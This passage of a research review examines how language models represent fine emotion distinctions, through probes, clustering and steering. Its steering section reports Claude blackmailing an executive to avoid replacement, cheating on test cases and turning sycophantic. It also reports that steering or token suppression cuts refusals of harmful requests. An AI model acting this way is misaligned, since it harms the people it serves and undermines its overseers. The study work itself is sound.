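But Demszky and colleagues also found that all 27 emotions were statistically separable, as Iyer and colleagues note. They looked for patterns shared by two separate sets of ratings, much as Cowen and Keltner had done. The two results are not fully independent, since Alan Cowen worked on both studies. Still, human judgements can evidently fall into a few coarse groups while containing finer distinctions, which fits the inherited-coarseness view.

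The released dataset leaves out some of the disagreement between raters, because Demszky and colleagues dropped labels that only one rater had chosen. A comment marked "fear" may also have been labelled "nervousness" by one rater. About one in six of the 43,410 training comments still had several labels. Iyer and colleagues kept the 36,308 that had exactly one, of which 12,823 were neutral, only 85 were labelled nervousness and 39 were labelled grief. Results for nervousness therefore rest on very few comments and on one of the least reliable labels in the dataset.

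GoEmotions also measures something different from the psychologists' index. Its raters judged what strangers had felt, while Ines and Karl judged their own feelings. The raters' agreement measures how well a feeling comes across in a few lines of text. A writer might know she was nervous and still not make it clear to readers.

### Granularity in a person's writing

Researchers have also tried to measure granularity without asking people for ratings. In *Emotion Granularity from Text*, Vishnubhotla, Teodorescu and colleagues (2024) computed it from social media posts, using a lexicon that scores nearly 10,000 English words for their association with eight emotions. "Terrified", for example, would score high for fear. They averaged the word scores in each of a user's posts to get a series of scores for each emotion. They correlated the series for each pair of emotions and reversed the sign,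 so a user whose anger and sadness words keep appearing in the same posts gets a low granularity score.

They did not use the ICC, because the scores aren't comparable across emotions. A 0.9 for anger may not represent the same strength of feeling as a 0.9 for joy, since people express some emotions more openly than others. Correlating ranks avoids that comparison, because each post is ranked for an emotion only against the same user's other posts. They also removed words associated with both emotions in a pair, because a shared word would raise both scores regardless of what the writer meant.

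Their main dataset contained more than 19,000 Twitter users who had disclosed one of eight mental health conditions, and about 6,000 comparison users. Negative granularity was lower than in the comparison group for every condition except major depressive disorder. A separate group of users who reported depression did have lower scores, both on Twitter and in a smaller Reddit dataset. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether these users wrote in vaguer language in general. The users' nouns and verbs were about as specific as everyone else's, so the difference seems particular to emotion words.

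The measure is still far from testing whether people can tell fear from nervousness. It covers only four negative emotions: anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also removed "anxious" and other words closely tied to mental health, because they wanted to compare emotional expression rather than find people discussing a diagnosis. Two emotions may also appear together because of the topic. For example, someone who posts about a violent crime may feel both fear and anger. The researchers recommend using the measure only to assess groups, never individuals.

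A researcher could apply the same calculation to a language model's answers before and after preference training to see whether emotion words appear together more often afterward. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues could treat a series of posts as a rough record of one person's life, which a model's answers to unrelated users are not. The prompts would largely determine which emotions appeared, so both versions of the model would have to answer the same ones.

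### Why accuracy is not granularity

Studies of AI sometimes use "granularity" for a different quantity. Lomas, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans*, asked 24 people to rate how well computer-generated pictures expressed emotions such as amusement and resentment. They describe this as assessing the "emotional granularity" of image generators, but they measured how closely a picture matched a word. The psychologists' index involves no such comparison, because nobody knows the correct ratings for how a person felt on a given day. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* points out that people may react to the same event with different emotions.

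Accuracy does not measure granularity. Suppose a model labels every frightened comment "nervousness" and every nervous comment "fear". It is wrong every time, but it separates the two perfectly. Suppose another model labels both kinds of comment "fear", so it doesn't distinguish them at all. Only 85 of the 36,308 single-label GoEmotions comments are nervous, so this mistake lowers the second model's overall accuracy by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, and it could still top a leaderboard.

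Choosing a label also gives less information than rating. A person completing a diary can report strong fear and mild guilt at once. A model that has to choose one of 28 labels gives only its first choice, which doesn't show whether another emotion was a close second or didn't fit at all. To compute anything like the psychologists' index, a researcher would have to ask the model to rate several negative emotions for every text in a set, then calculate the ICC across the texts. Even then, the index would measure how finely the model distinguishes other people's feelings, whereas the diaries measure how finely people distinguish their own.

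### A fair human baseline

A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts and instructions, and would score individual people as well as the group. A researcher could set aside one rater at a time, measure how often that rater agrees with the others, and then measure how often the model agrees with those same others. If a typical rater agrees with the rest about nervousness 40% of the time, a model that also agrees 40% of the time has done as well as a typical rater. The conventional comparison, against a single published label, would show the same model failing on most of the nervous comments.

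The texts would need to include enough pairs of similar emotions. Equal numbers of frightened and nervous messages, for example, would keep common emotions from dominating the score. Ideally, the writers would also say what they had felt. Readers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the writer, and a model trained on human text may share their mistake. If the person who wrote the hospital message says she felt dread, researchers can check both the readers and the model against her answer.

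Different claims about a model also require different tasks for the people it is compared with. For ratings of several emotions, researchers can calculate the ICC for people and models from the same texts. For the arrangement of hidden states, asking people to sort emotion words into piles or judge how similar two emotions are gives a better comparison than asking them to name an emotion. For behaviour, researchers could test whether people and models choose different replies for a frightened user and a nervous one.

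A human baseline can show whether a model's distinctions are unusually coarse, but not how preference training changed them. Suppose readers tell frightened messages from nervous ones 70% of the time, and a model does so 80% of the time before preference training and 70% afterwards. The tuned model matches people, but it has become worse at telling the two apart.

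## Whether hidden states keep similar emotions apart

Hidden states in tuned models separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones much more widely than they separate similar emotions such as fear and nervousness. A linear probe can still recover many of the fine labels, so the smaller differences partly remain. Iyer and colleagues found both results in seven tuned models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used the 36,308 single-label GoEmotions comments and compared the 28 fine labels with the seven emotion families and the four sentiment classes.

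### Naming the emotion

The simplest test is to ask a model which emotion a comment expresses. Iyer and colleagues scored the answers with macro F1. Suppose 20 comments are nervous, and a model answers "nervousness" for ten comments, five of them correctly. It has found 25% of the nervous comments, and 50% of its "nervousness" answers are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, here 0.33. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, which suits this dataset because a very rare label such as nervousness counts as much as a very common one such as neutral.

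When the models had to supply their own word, they scored between 0.09 and 0.20, and between 19% and 49% of their answers matched none of the labels. Some of those answers were plausible emotion words that GoEmotions does not include. Showing the models all 28 labels raised the six larger models' scores to between 0.21 and 0.29, but their accuracy was only 21% to 27%. A program that always answered "neutral" would get 35%, so every model must have given another answer to many comments that the raters had marked neutral. Part of the disagreement was therefore about whether a comment expressed any emotion.

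The same six models scored 0.33 to 0.37 when Iyer and colleagues asked for one of the seven families, and 0.35 to 0.43 when they asked for one of the four sentiments. Iyer and colleagues also converted the models' earlier answers from the full list to the matching families and sentiments. For sentiment, the converted answers scored higher than the direct ones in five of the six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 0.44 against 0.35. The direct scores therefore may not mean that the models represent emotions in broad terms.

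When a model scores better with seven emotion labels than with 28, much of the improvement can come from more lenient marking. If it labels a nervous comment "fear", the answer is wrong with 28 labels but right with seven, because the smaller set counts nervousness as fear. Better scores on broad labels are therefore not evidence that the model represents emotions in broad categories.

### Clusters that follow valence

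Hidden states are better evidence than the names a model gives to emotions, because naming also depends on vocabulary and on following instructions. Iyer and colleagues took the hidden state just before each answer and used k-means to group the comments. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps.

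Iyer and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35 and measured separation with the silhouette score. The score compares a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Two clusters gave the best score in all seven models. The split mostly followed valence: positive and negative comments fell on the expected side 78% to 84% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random split. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not divide as neatly. They ran this analysis at the layer where clusters matched the 28 labels best, which should have favoured fine groups, if anything.

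They also measured how many clusters it took to come close to the best match with each set of labels: 13 to 17 for the 28 labels, 3 to 6 for the families, and 2 to 4 for the sentiments. Part of that difference is expected, since even a model that separated all 28 emotions perfectly would need more clusters to match 28 labels than to match four. The quality of the match is more informative. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match), 28 clusters scored only 0.17 to 0.21 against the 28 labels at the best layer.

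With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label landed in the same cluster 14% to 18% of the time. The rate was 5% to 6% for comments with different labels from the same family, and about 3% for comments from different families. Comments that shared an exact label were at least twice as likely to land together as those that shared only a family, so even the clusters carry some information about fine distinctions between emotions.

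Some pairs of labels overlapped much more than others. In every model, fear and nervousness ranked in the top three of the 378 possible pairs for how often they shared a cluster. Embarrassment and remorse were always in the top seven, and grief and sadness in the top eleven. Anger and disgust also overlapped more than usual, although the dataset puts them in different families.

The exact ranking of emotion pairs is less reliable. When Iyer and colleagues switched to another clustering algorithm and distance measure, the new ranking's correlation with the original ranged from 0.03 to 0.69, depending on the model. The result for fear and nervousness also depends on a rare label that human raters had trouble agreeing on.

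The match with the 28 labels also depends on the prompt and on which hidden states are used. In the smallest model, it fell from 0.17 to 0.11 when Iyer and colleagues gave the model only the comment, without the question about emotion. It fell to 0.05 when they kept the question but averaged the hidden states over the words of the comment. Their clusters therefore describe how a model arranges comments when it is about to name an emotion, and it may arrange them differently when it is about to comfort someone.

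### Fine labels that a probe can recover

Linear probes on the same hidden states scored 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 labels, 0.51 to 0.56 on the families and 0.62 to 0.65 on the sentiments. A probe that always answered "neutral" would score about 0.02 on the 28 labels, so the hidden states contain much more information about fine distinctions than the clusters show.

| Model | Naming from the full list (macro F1) | Probe for 28 labels (macro F1) | Match between two clusters and valence | Clusters needed for 28 / 7 / 4 labels |
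|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.055 | 0.376 | 80% | 17 / 3 / 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.404 | 78% | 13 / 4 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.242 | 0.378 | 80% | 15 / 4 / 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.208 | 0.368 | 81% | 14 / 4 / 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.250 | 0.360 | 80% | 15 / 6 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.245 | 0.365 | 84% | 13 / 3 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.289 | 0.401 | 82% | 15 / 6 / 3 |

The probes did better than the models' own answers, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. That doesn't prove the model had the right answer and failed to give it. The probe was trained on about 25,000 labelled comments and could learn how GoEmotions raters use each label, while the model answered without any examples.

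A few comments can also change these scores considerably, because the nervousness and grief labels each counted as much as neutral even though the test set contained only about 13 nervous comments and 6 grieving ones.

Iyer and colleagues also calculated the average hidden state for each label and found that the 28 averages spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions. If the models tracked only valence and arousal, the number should be closer to two. Noise from averaging as few as 39 comments would push the number up, but this is still some evidence that the models represent more than those two dimensions.

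### How four groups can form two clusters

A small made-up example shows how the same hidden states can form two clusters and still contain finer labels. Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers. The first is valence, at −10 for unpleasant comments and +10 for pleasant ones. The second separates emotions of the same valence:

| Emotion | Valence | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | −10 | +1 |
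| Nervousness | −10 | −1 |
| Excitement | +10 | +1 |
| Gratitude | +10 | −1 |

Each emotion has the same number of comments, and they scatter around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction.

If a researcher asks for two clusters, k-means puts fear with nervousness and excitement with gratitude. A typical frightened comment is about 0.5 away from other frightened comments and about 2 away from nervous ones, so its average distance within its cluster is about 1.3. Its average distance to the pleasant cluster is about 20. The silhouette score is the difference between the two distances, divided by the larger one:

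(20 − 1.3) / 20 ≈ 0.94

With four clusters, each emotion gets its own. The average distance within a cluster falls to 0.53, but the nearest other cluster is now only 2.05 away:

(2.05 − 0.53) / 2.05 ≈ 0.74

Two clusters get the better score even though there are four real groups. A linear probe can still tell the four groups apart. It can separate fear from nervousness by checking whether the second number is above or below zero. Each group's centre is more than three standard deviations from that line, so the probe would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

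If the points scattered less, with a standard deviation below about 0.06, four clusters would score higher than two. Real hidden states are also much messier than this example. K-means with four clusters would find all four groups here, but with 28 clusters on real hidden states it did not come close to matching the 28 GoEmotions labels, and probes on those states made many mistakes.

### What "overcompression" means

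Overcompression means that hidden states group by broad affect more than by fine labels. As the example shows, the finer differences can still be intact. Even a small difference can strongly affect what a model does, because a later layer can give it a large weight.

The GoEmotions raters' own judgements fall into sentiment groups too, so overcompression doesn't mean that models distinguish emotions less finely than people do. Iyer and colleagues kept only comments with a single label, so they could not check whether the pairs of emotions that share a cluster are the ones raters confuse.

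Iyer and colleagues tested no base models, so their results also don't show whether preference training caused the pattern. If the matching base models had the same two clusters, that would support the view that the coarseness is inherited. If the base models separated similar emotions more clearly, some part of tuning would be responsible, though it could be the imitation stage rather than preference training.

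### Testing close pairs directly

Iyer and colleagues trained each probe on all 28 labels at once. A probe trained this way could score 0.40 by doing well on gratitude, love and anger while failing to distinguish fear from nervousness. They note that probes trained on pairs of labels would be a stronger test.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It used a separate linear probe for each of the 45 pairs among ten emotions, and compared it with a simple classifier that uses only which words a text contains and gives more weight to distinctive ones. Some of the results were:

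| Pair | Probe on hidden states | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Angry and lonely | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The hidden-state probe did better than the words alone for all of these emotions except those in the first row, but it could barely separate the pairs that differ mainly in intensity. More training examples would probably not help much. A probe for all ten emotions gained 4.9 percentage points as the examples per emotion rose from 80 to 320, but only 0.4 of those points came from the last 80 examples.

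These results show that a probe can be excellent at telling anger from loneliness and nearly useless at telling "afraid" from "terrified". They don't show whether the poor result comes from the model or the labels. If people choose loosely between "afraid" and "terrified" when they write, no reader could do much better than 60%. Human scores on the same texts would settle this. Fear and nervousness might also be easier to separate than "afraid" and "terrified", because they often differ in the situations that cause them as well as in intensity.

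### Emotion without emotion words

A probe may also succeed by detecting emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, tested this with 96 short vignettes that contain no emotion words, twelve for each of eight emotions, spread over three topics. Grief, for instance, came from a bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts covered the same topics neutrally.

Keeman tested six models and measured each probe by AUROC. For a probe that separates emotional from neutral texts, AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen emotional text above a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On this task, every model reached at least 0.999 within the first 9% to 38% of its layers.

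The emotional vignettes were more vivid than the neutral texts, so the probe might have detected vivid writing rather than emotion. Keeman therefore wrote 24 detailed neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and the calibration of a spectrometer. In the one model used for this check, the probe gave these texts an average 0.04 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, and classified none of the 24 as emotional. The highest score among them, 0.34, was for a description of a salt flat.

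Sorting the vignettes into the eight emotions was harder. Probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with at least 0.999 on texts that contained emotion words. Scores fell by 4.6% to 6.6% in the models with 1 billion parameters and by 1.1% to 1.9% in those with 8 or 9 billion. When Keeman switched off one attention layer in a tuned 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. No single layer was that important in the larger models.

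Probes trained on the vignettes worked well on texts with emotion words, scoring 0.92 to 0.96. Probes trained on those texts did worse on the vignettes, scoring 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that the probes trained on texts with emotion words relied partly on those words, so a high probe score on ordinary text may exaggerate how well a model recognises an emotion from the situation.

The probe results show that recognising that a user is in distress is much easier than identifying the feeling. Even a small model would probably detect that something is wrong in the hospital message from the start of this report, although the message contains no emotion word. Keeman infers that models detect emotion and categorise it by separate mechanisms, but the probe results alone don't establish that, because choosing among eight categories is harder than choosing between two.

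That doesn't mean it would distinguish dread from nervousness, since no two of Keeman's eight emotions were that close. Keeman wrote all the vignettes alone, and no panel of readers confirmed which emotion each conveyed. The probes may also have learned to recognize situations typical of each emotion rather than the emotion itself. Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion were alike across topics, and none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with so few vignettes, each test had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting the small differences involved.

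### Differences between layers and prompts

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested which layers of a model carry recoverable information about emotion. They assembled more than 400,000 Reddit-style texts and trained probes to sort them into six basic emotions plus neutral. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 14% before the first layer, which is chance for seven categories. It rose to 64% a quarter of the way through the model and 80% three-quarters of the way through, then slipped to 79% at the end. Llama 3.2 3B peaked at 78% halfway through. Probing only the last layer can therefore understate how much information about emotion a model's hidden states contain, though the drop from the peak was small in these models.

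Zhang and Zhong also compared the probes with the models' own answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was right 72% of the time and the model's answer 51% of the time. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. Iyer and colleagues, who used 28 labels, still found a wide gap between probes and answers in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Larger models may learn to name broad emotions reliably before they can name fine ones. The labels could also explain the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-32B labeled Zhang and Zhong's texts and wrote or rewrote many of them, and other Qwen models may easily match labels from their own model family. Zhang and Zhong's probes were also small neural networks, so they could use information that a linear probe would miss.

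Zhang and Zhong's probes gave almost inseparable outputs for anger and disgust, and the two emotions often shared clusters in the study by Iyer and colleagues. Psychologists disagree about the boundary between the two, so this overlap is weak evidence that a model has lost a distinction.

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) investigated why some earlier studies had located emotion in early layers and others in middle ones. They probed five tuned models on four datasets, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. On Twitter posts, the probe at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was right 54% of the time without the instruction and 79% with it. Their explanation is that a model keeps emotional information until the end only when predicting the next word requires it. Otherwise, later layers may replace it with more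 useful information. If so, emotions could look blurred at the final layer during another task even though they were clearer a few layers earlier.

They then tested whether emotion vectors from one dataset would work on another. They took pairs of texts in which only one expressed a given emotion, and counted a success when that text lay further along the emotion's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fear vector from a set of personal accounts succeeded on 92% of pairs from the same set. A fear vector from texts written by a language model succeeded on 95% of pairs from those accounts. The two vectors seem to capture much the same concept despite their very different sources. Reichman, Avsian and Heck similarly found in *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2026) that a small set of emotional dimensions carried over to eight datasets in five languages.

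This consistency makes it less likely that probes merely learn the quirks of one dataset. But Maheswaran and Desarkar studied only six basic emotions, and they warn that finer-grained emotions may overlap too much to have such clear directions.

### Many words for similar feelings

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose the same emotion words as people. Their benchmark, EXPRESS, contains nearly 34,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, so it doesn't depend on strangers guessing what someone felt. The researchers hid the emotion word in each post and had 14 models fill it in. The hidden words cover 251 emotions.

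Without examples, the models chose the author's exact word between 5% and 32% of the time. Shu and colleagues also gave each word a profile showing which of eight basic emotions it involves and whether it is positive or negative. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile, so choosing one for the other counts as a match. The profiles still matched only 10% to 39% of the time. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which matched 36% of the words and 44% of the profiles when given four similar posts as examples.

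The three best chat models overused "anxious" and "frustrated" where people had written words such as "restless", "panicked", "agitated" and "annoyed". They also tended to choose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". We would expect this kind of wording if the narrowing view were correct. But Shu and colleagues did not test the base versions of these models, so the pattern may have existed before preference training.

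The models' answers may also have varied less than people's because the models were set to give the most likely word every time. Suppose people in a certain situation write "anxious" 30% of the time, "stressed" 25%, "panicked" 25% and "restless" 20%. With that setting, a model that had learned those percentages exactly would still answer "anxious" every time.

GPT-4o's word for an emotion could differ from the author's without being a mistake. Shu and colleagues showed three emotion experts 213 posts for which the two words had different profiles, without telling them which word was the model's. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. All three agreed on only 36% of the posts. Because the experts preferred the model's word about as often as the author's, a low score for exact matches is a poor measure of how finely the model represents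 emotions.

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models 5,000 sentences, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words as the next word. They then looked for pairs in which one emotion seems to be a specific kind of another.

For each pair of words, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities for every sentence and added up the results. This total, the pair's overlap, is large when both words tend to be likely for the same sentences. Suppose fear accounts for 40% of nervousness's overlap with all the words, but nervousness accounts for only 10% of fear's. The model then tends to give fear some probability when a sentence suggests nervousness, but the reverse is much less true. If the threshold is 30%, nervousness becomes a branch of fear. Repeating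 this for every pair produces a tree, with broad emotions near the root and specific ones further out.

GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1's trees grew larger and deeper as the model increased from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger Llama models also produced deeper trees on GoEmotions comments. Emotions that psychologists group together usually ended up near one another, but the match with a published emotion wheel did not improve steadily with size. By one measure, the correlations were 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51, from the smallest Llama model to the largest.

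In a separate test with 2,700 scenarios, the 405-billion-parameter model named the exact emotion intended 15% of the time and chose a word from the correct group, out of six broad groups, 87% of the time. The 15% figure may overstate how much the model blurs emotions within a group, because several words in the same group may fit a scenario equally well. The fear group alone contained 17 words. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and Okawa and colleagues did not confirm that each one suited its intended word better than the alternatives.

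The trees describe what a model is likely to say, and its hidden states may arrange emotions differently. Okawa and colleagues also clustered internal representations of the 135 emotions and found deeper hierarchies in larger models, but those groupings differed from the ones psychologists use.

Studies disagree about whether larger models distinguish emotions better. Okawa and colleagues found more structure in larger models, and both Keeman and the team of Zhang and Zhong found that larger models recognized broad emotions better. Iyer and colleagues found no steady improvement between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Their result could reflect unreliable GoEmotions labels, since a larger model can't predict a rater's arbitrary choice between fear and nervousness any better than a smaller one can. It could also mean that size helps mainly with broad emotions. Testing this would require reliable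 labels for pairs of similar emotions and models well above 9 billion parameters. The probe studies by Iyer and colleagues, Keeman, Zhang and Zhong, and Maheswaran and Desarkar tested no models above that size.

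## Whether models act on fine emotion distinctions or only on valence and arousal

A probe can detect a difference between fear and nervousness that the model never uses, so steering is a better test of what the model acts on. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors, which clearly changed its behavior. But we would expect most of the same effects from a model that tracked only valence and arousal. Only a few results suggest that the model acts on finer distinctions.

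### Building an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of the 171 emotion words, on topics such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to show the character's emotion through actions, body language, speech and thoughts. They used the same topics for every emotion, so a vector for "nervous" shouldn't simply reflect that stories about nervous people tend to involve interviews.

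Claude then read the stories, and the researchers averaged its hidden states for each emotion. Most of what such an average contains has nothing to do with the emotion, because all the stories are short pieces of English fiction, so they subtracted the average across all 171 emotions:

v(afraid) = average for "afraid" − average across all emotions

To clean the emotion vectors further, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which its activations varied most. They then took the directions that together accounted for half of this variation and removed them from every emotion vector.

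Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers. The average for "afraid" is (6, 2, 9), the average for "nervous" is (5, 4, 9), and the average across all emotions is (2, 1, 7). Subtracting the overall average gives (4, 1, 2) for "afraid" and (3, 3, 2) for "nervous". If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the third number, the last step sets it to zero, leaving (4, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.86, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions.

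The real vectors passed several checks. The "afraid" vector made words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely, and the "nervous" vector made "nervous" and "anxiety" more likely. Both raised the probability of the word fragment "trem", presumably from "trembling". The vectors' activity also depended on meaning, not just wording. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

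### Valence, arousal and the other 59%

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Clustering the vectors into ten groups produced interpretable families, such as one with joy, excitement and elation and another with sadness, grief and melancholy. These are clusters of emotion concepts, whereas Iyer and colleagues clustered individual comments.

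The other 59% of the variance could include many of the differences that valence and arousal leave out. For example, guilt is about something the person did, nostalgia is about the past, and jealousy involves a rival. Some of this 59% probably comes from Claude's writing habits instead. Frightened characters in its stories may have racing hearts more often than nervous ones do, and a vector would capture that habit along with the emotion.

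The percentages also depend on the word list. If the researchers had added fifty more synonyms for "happy" and "miserable", valence would have accounted for more of the variance in the same model.

A component with little variance can still have a large effect. Suppose one component has 26% of the variance and another has 1%, so typical differences along the first are about five times as large. If a later layer gives the second component ten times as much weight, the second changes the result about twice as much as the first. A component with high variance may also have no effect on a particular decision.

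### Steering Claude

In the first steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then steered Claude while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move an activity's win rate against an equally rated one from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively.

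Valence alone would predict this, since bliss is pleasant and hostility is not. The researchers steered with 35 vectors, enough for a better test. They could predict each vector's effect from human ratings of valence and arousal, then repeat the experiment and check whether the same prediction errors recur. Consistent errors would mean the model's preferences depend on something else about the emotions.

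The effects on misconduct were larger. In one test, Claude handles a company's email and learns two things: another AI system will soon replace it, and the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In another, Claude has to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistically possible, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. For the blackmail test the researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. They added or subtracted each vector at 5% of the typical length of a hidden state:

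| | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheats on the list task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it. Over the same range of steering for "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

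These numbers are weak evidence that models act on fine distinctions between emotions. Desperation is unpleasant and high in arousal, while calm is pleasant and low in arousal, so a model that acted only on valence and arousal would show the same pattern.

In the blackmail test, steering Claude towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the behaviour. Arousal might, if Claude's "happy" vector isn't high in arousal. The result for nervousness is harder to explain with valence and arousal. Steering against "nervous" increased blackmail, whereas steering against "desperate" reduced it, although both emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal. When steered against "nervous", Claude reasoned confidently and showed few moral reservations. That makes sense if nervousness makes an agent hesitate and desperation makes it take risks, much as they do in people.

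This is the study's best evidence that Claude acts on finer emotional distinctions than valence and arousal. But the researchers did not choose the two emotions to match on those dimensions, and the result comes from one kind of scenario.

Steering Claude weakly with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but steering strongly made it expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Claude often did the same when the researchers steered strongly against "calm", so high arousal may be enough to cause the exposure, even though it seems like something an angry person would do and a desperate one would not.

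The researchers also tested sycophancy, meaning agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it. Steering away from them reduced it but made Claude harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters, and Claude normally disagrees politely. When steered towards "loving", Claude called the supposed ability "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". Steering away from "loving" made it blunter than usual, and steering away from "calm" made it swear and tell the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. Valence would predict the increase in sycophancy, since all three emotions are pleasant. Arousal could explain the difference between the blunt reply and the frantic one.

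### Choices that follow valence

In many open models, valence has an effect of its own. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had unsteered models describe visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The models then reread their descriptions while the researchers added a valence vector to the passages about only one zone. With steering off again, each model chose which zone to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so any effect had to come from the hidden states the model had stored while reading.

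In five of seven models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects. When the researchers gave one model, OLMo 2 32B, a tool for removing the steering, it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% of turns under steering in random directions.

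Berg and Kaiser also repeated the zone experiment on OLMo 2 at different stages of training. Hidden valence had little influence on the model's choices after imitation training. Most of its influence appeared during DPO, although the valence vector hardly changed. At least in this model, preference training made valence matter more for behaviour, which could make fine distinctions between emotions relatively less important without erasing them.

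The experiment can't show whether that happened, because Berg and Kaiser didn't compare specific emotions. They built their vector from four pleasant states, including relief and serenity, and four unpleasant ones, including frustration and dread, and pooled the states within each group. The same design would work with a dread vector for one zone and a frustration vector for the other, as long as the two emotions should lead the model to answer the final question differently.

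### The valence-arousal plane

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the two dimensions directly. They built vectors for the 27 GoEmotions labels by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. They also asked each model to rate the 27 words for valence and arousal, then used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best matched the ratings. This gave perpendicular valence and arousal axes. The emotions formed a rough circle on the plane defined by these axes, as in Russell's circumplex.

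In Llama 3.1 8B, positions on the two axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are high partly because the regression was fitted to those ratings. Human ratings of 44,728 English words are a harder test, and the correlations with them were 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because a single word gives little information about how activated someone is.

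Steering along the valence and arousal axes changed behaviour as well as tone. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Adding arousal at a strength of 0.30 reduced this to 59.5%, and subtracting the same amount increased it to about 94%. Steering along random directions made almost no difference. The model agreed with a user's political opinions 78% of the time without steering, 84% with more arousal and 61% with less. Reducing valence lowered agreement more, to 47%. The effects were larger at the highest strengths, but much of the output was no longer normal text.

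Sun and colleagues attribute the effect on refusal to individual words. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", while its helpful answers are more likely to begin with "Here" or "Yes". These words lie in different parts of the plane, so changing arousal changes which opening is more likely. When the researchers stopped the model from updating the scores of 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, even without steering. Doing the same with 21 random words had no effect.

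If this explanation is right, an emotion vector can change behaviour without the model treating anyone as emotional. The vector may only make the model less likely to begin its response with "I can't". This is a problem for any steering study that judges behaviour by wording, whether it uses vectors for specific emotions or for valence and arousal.

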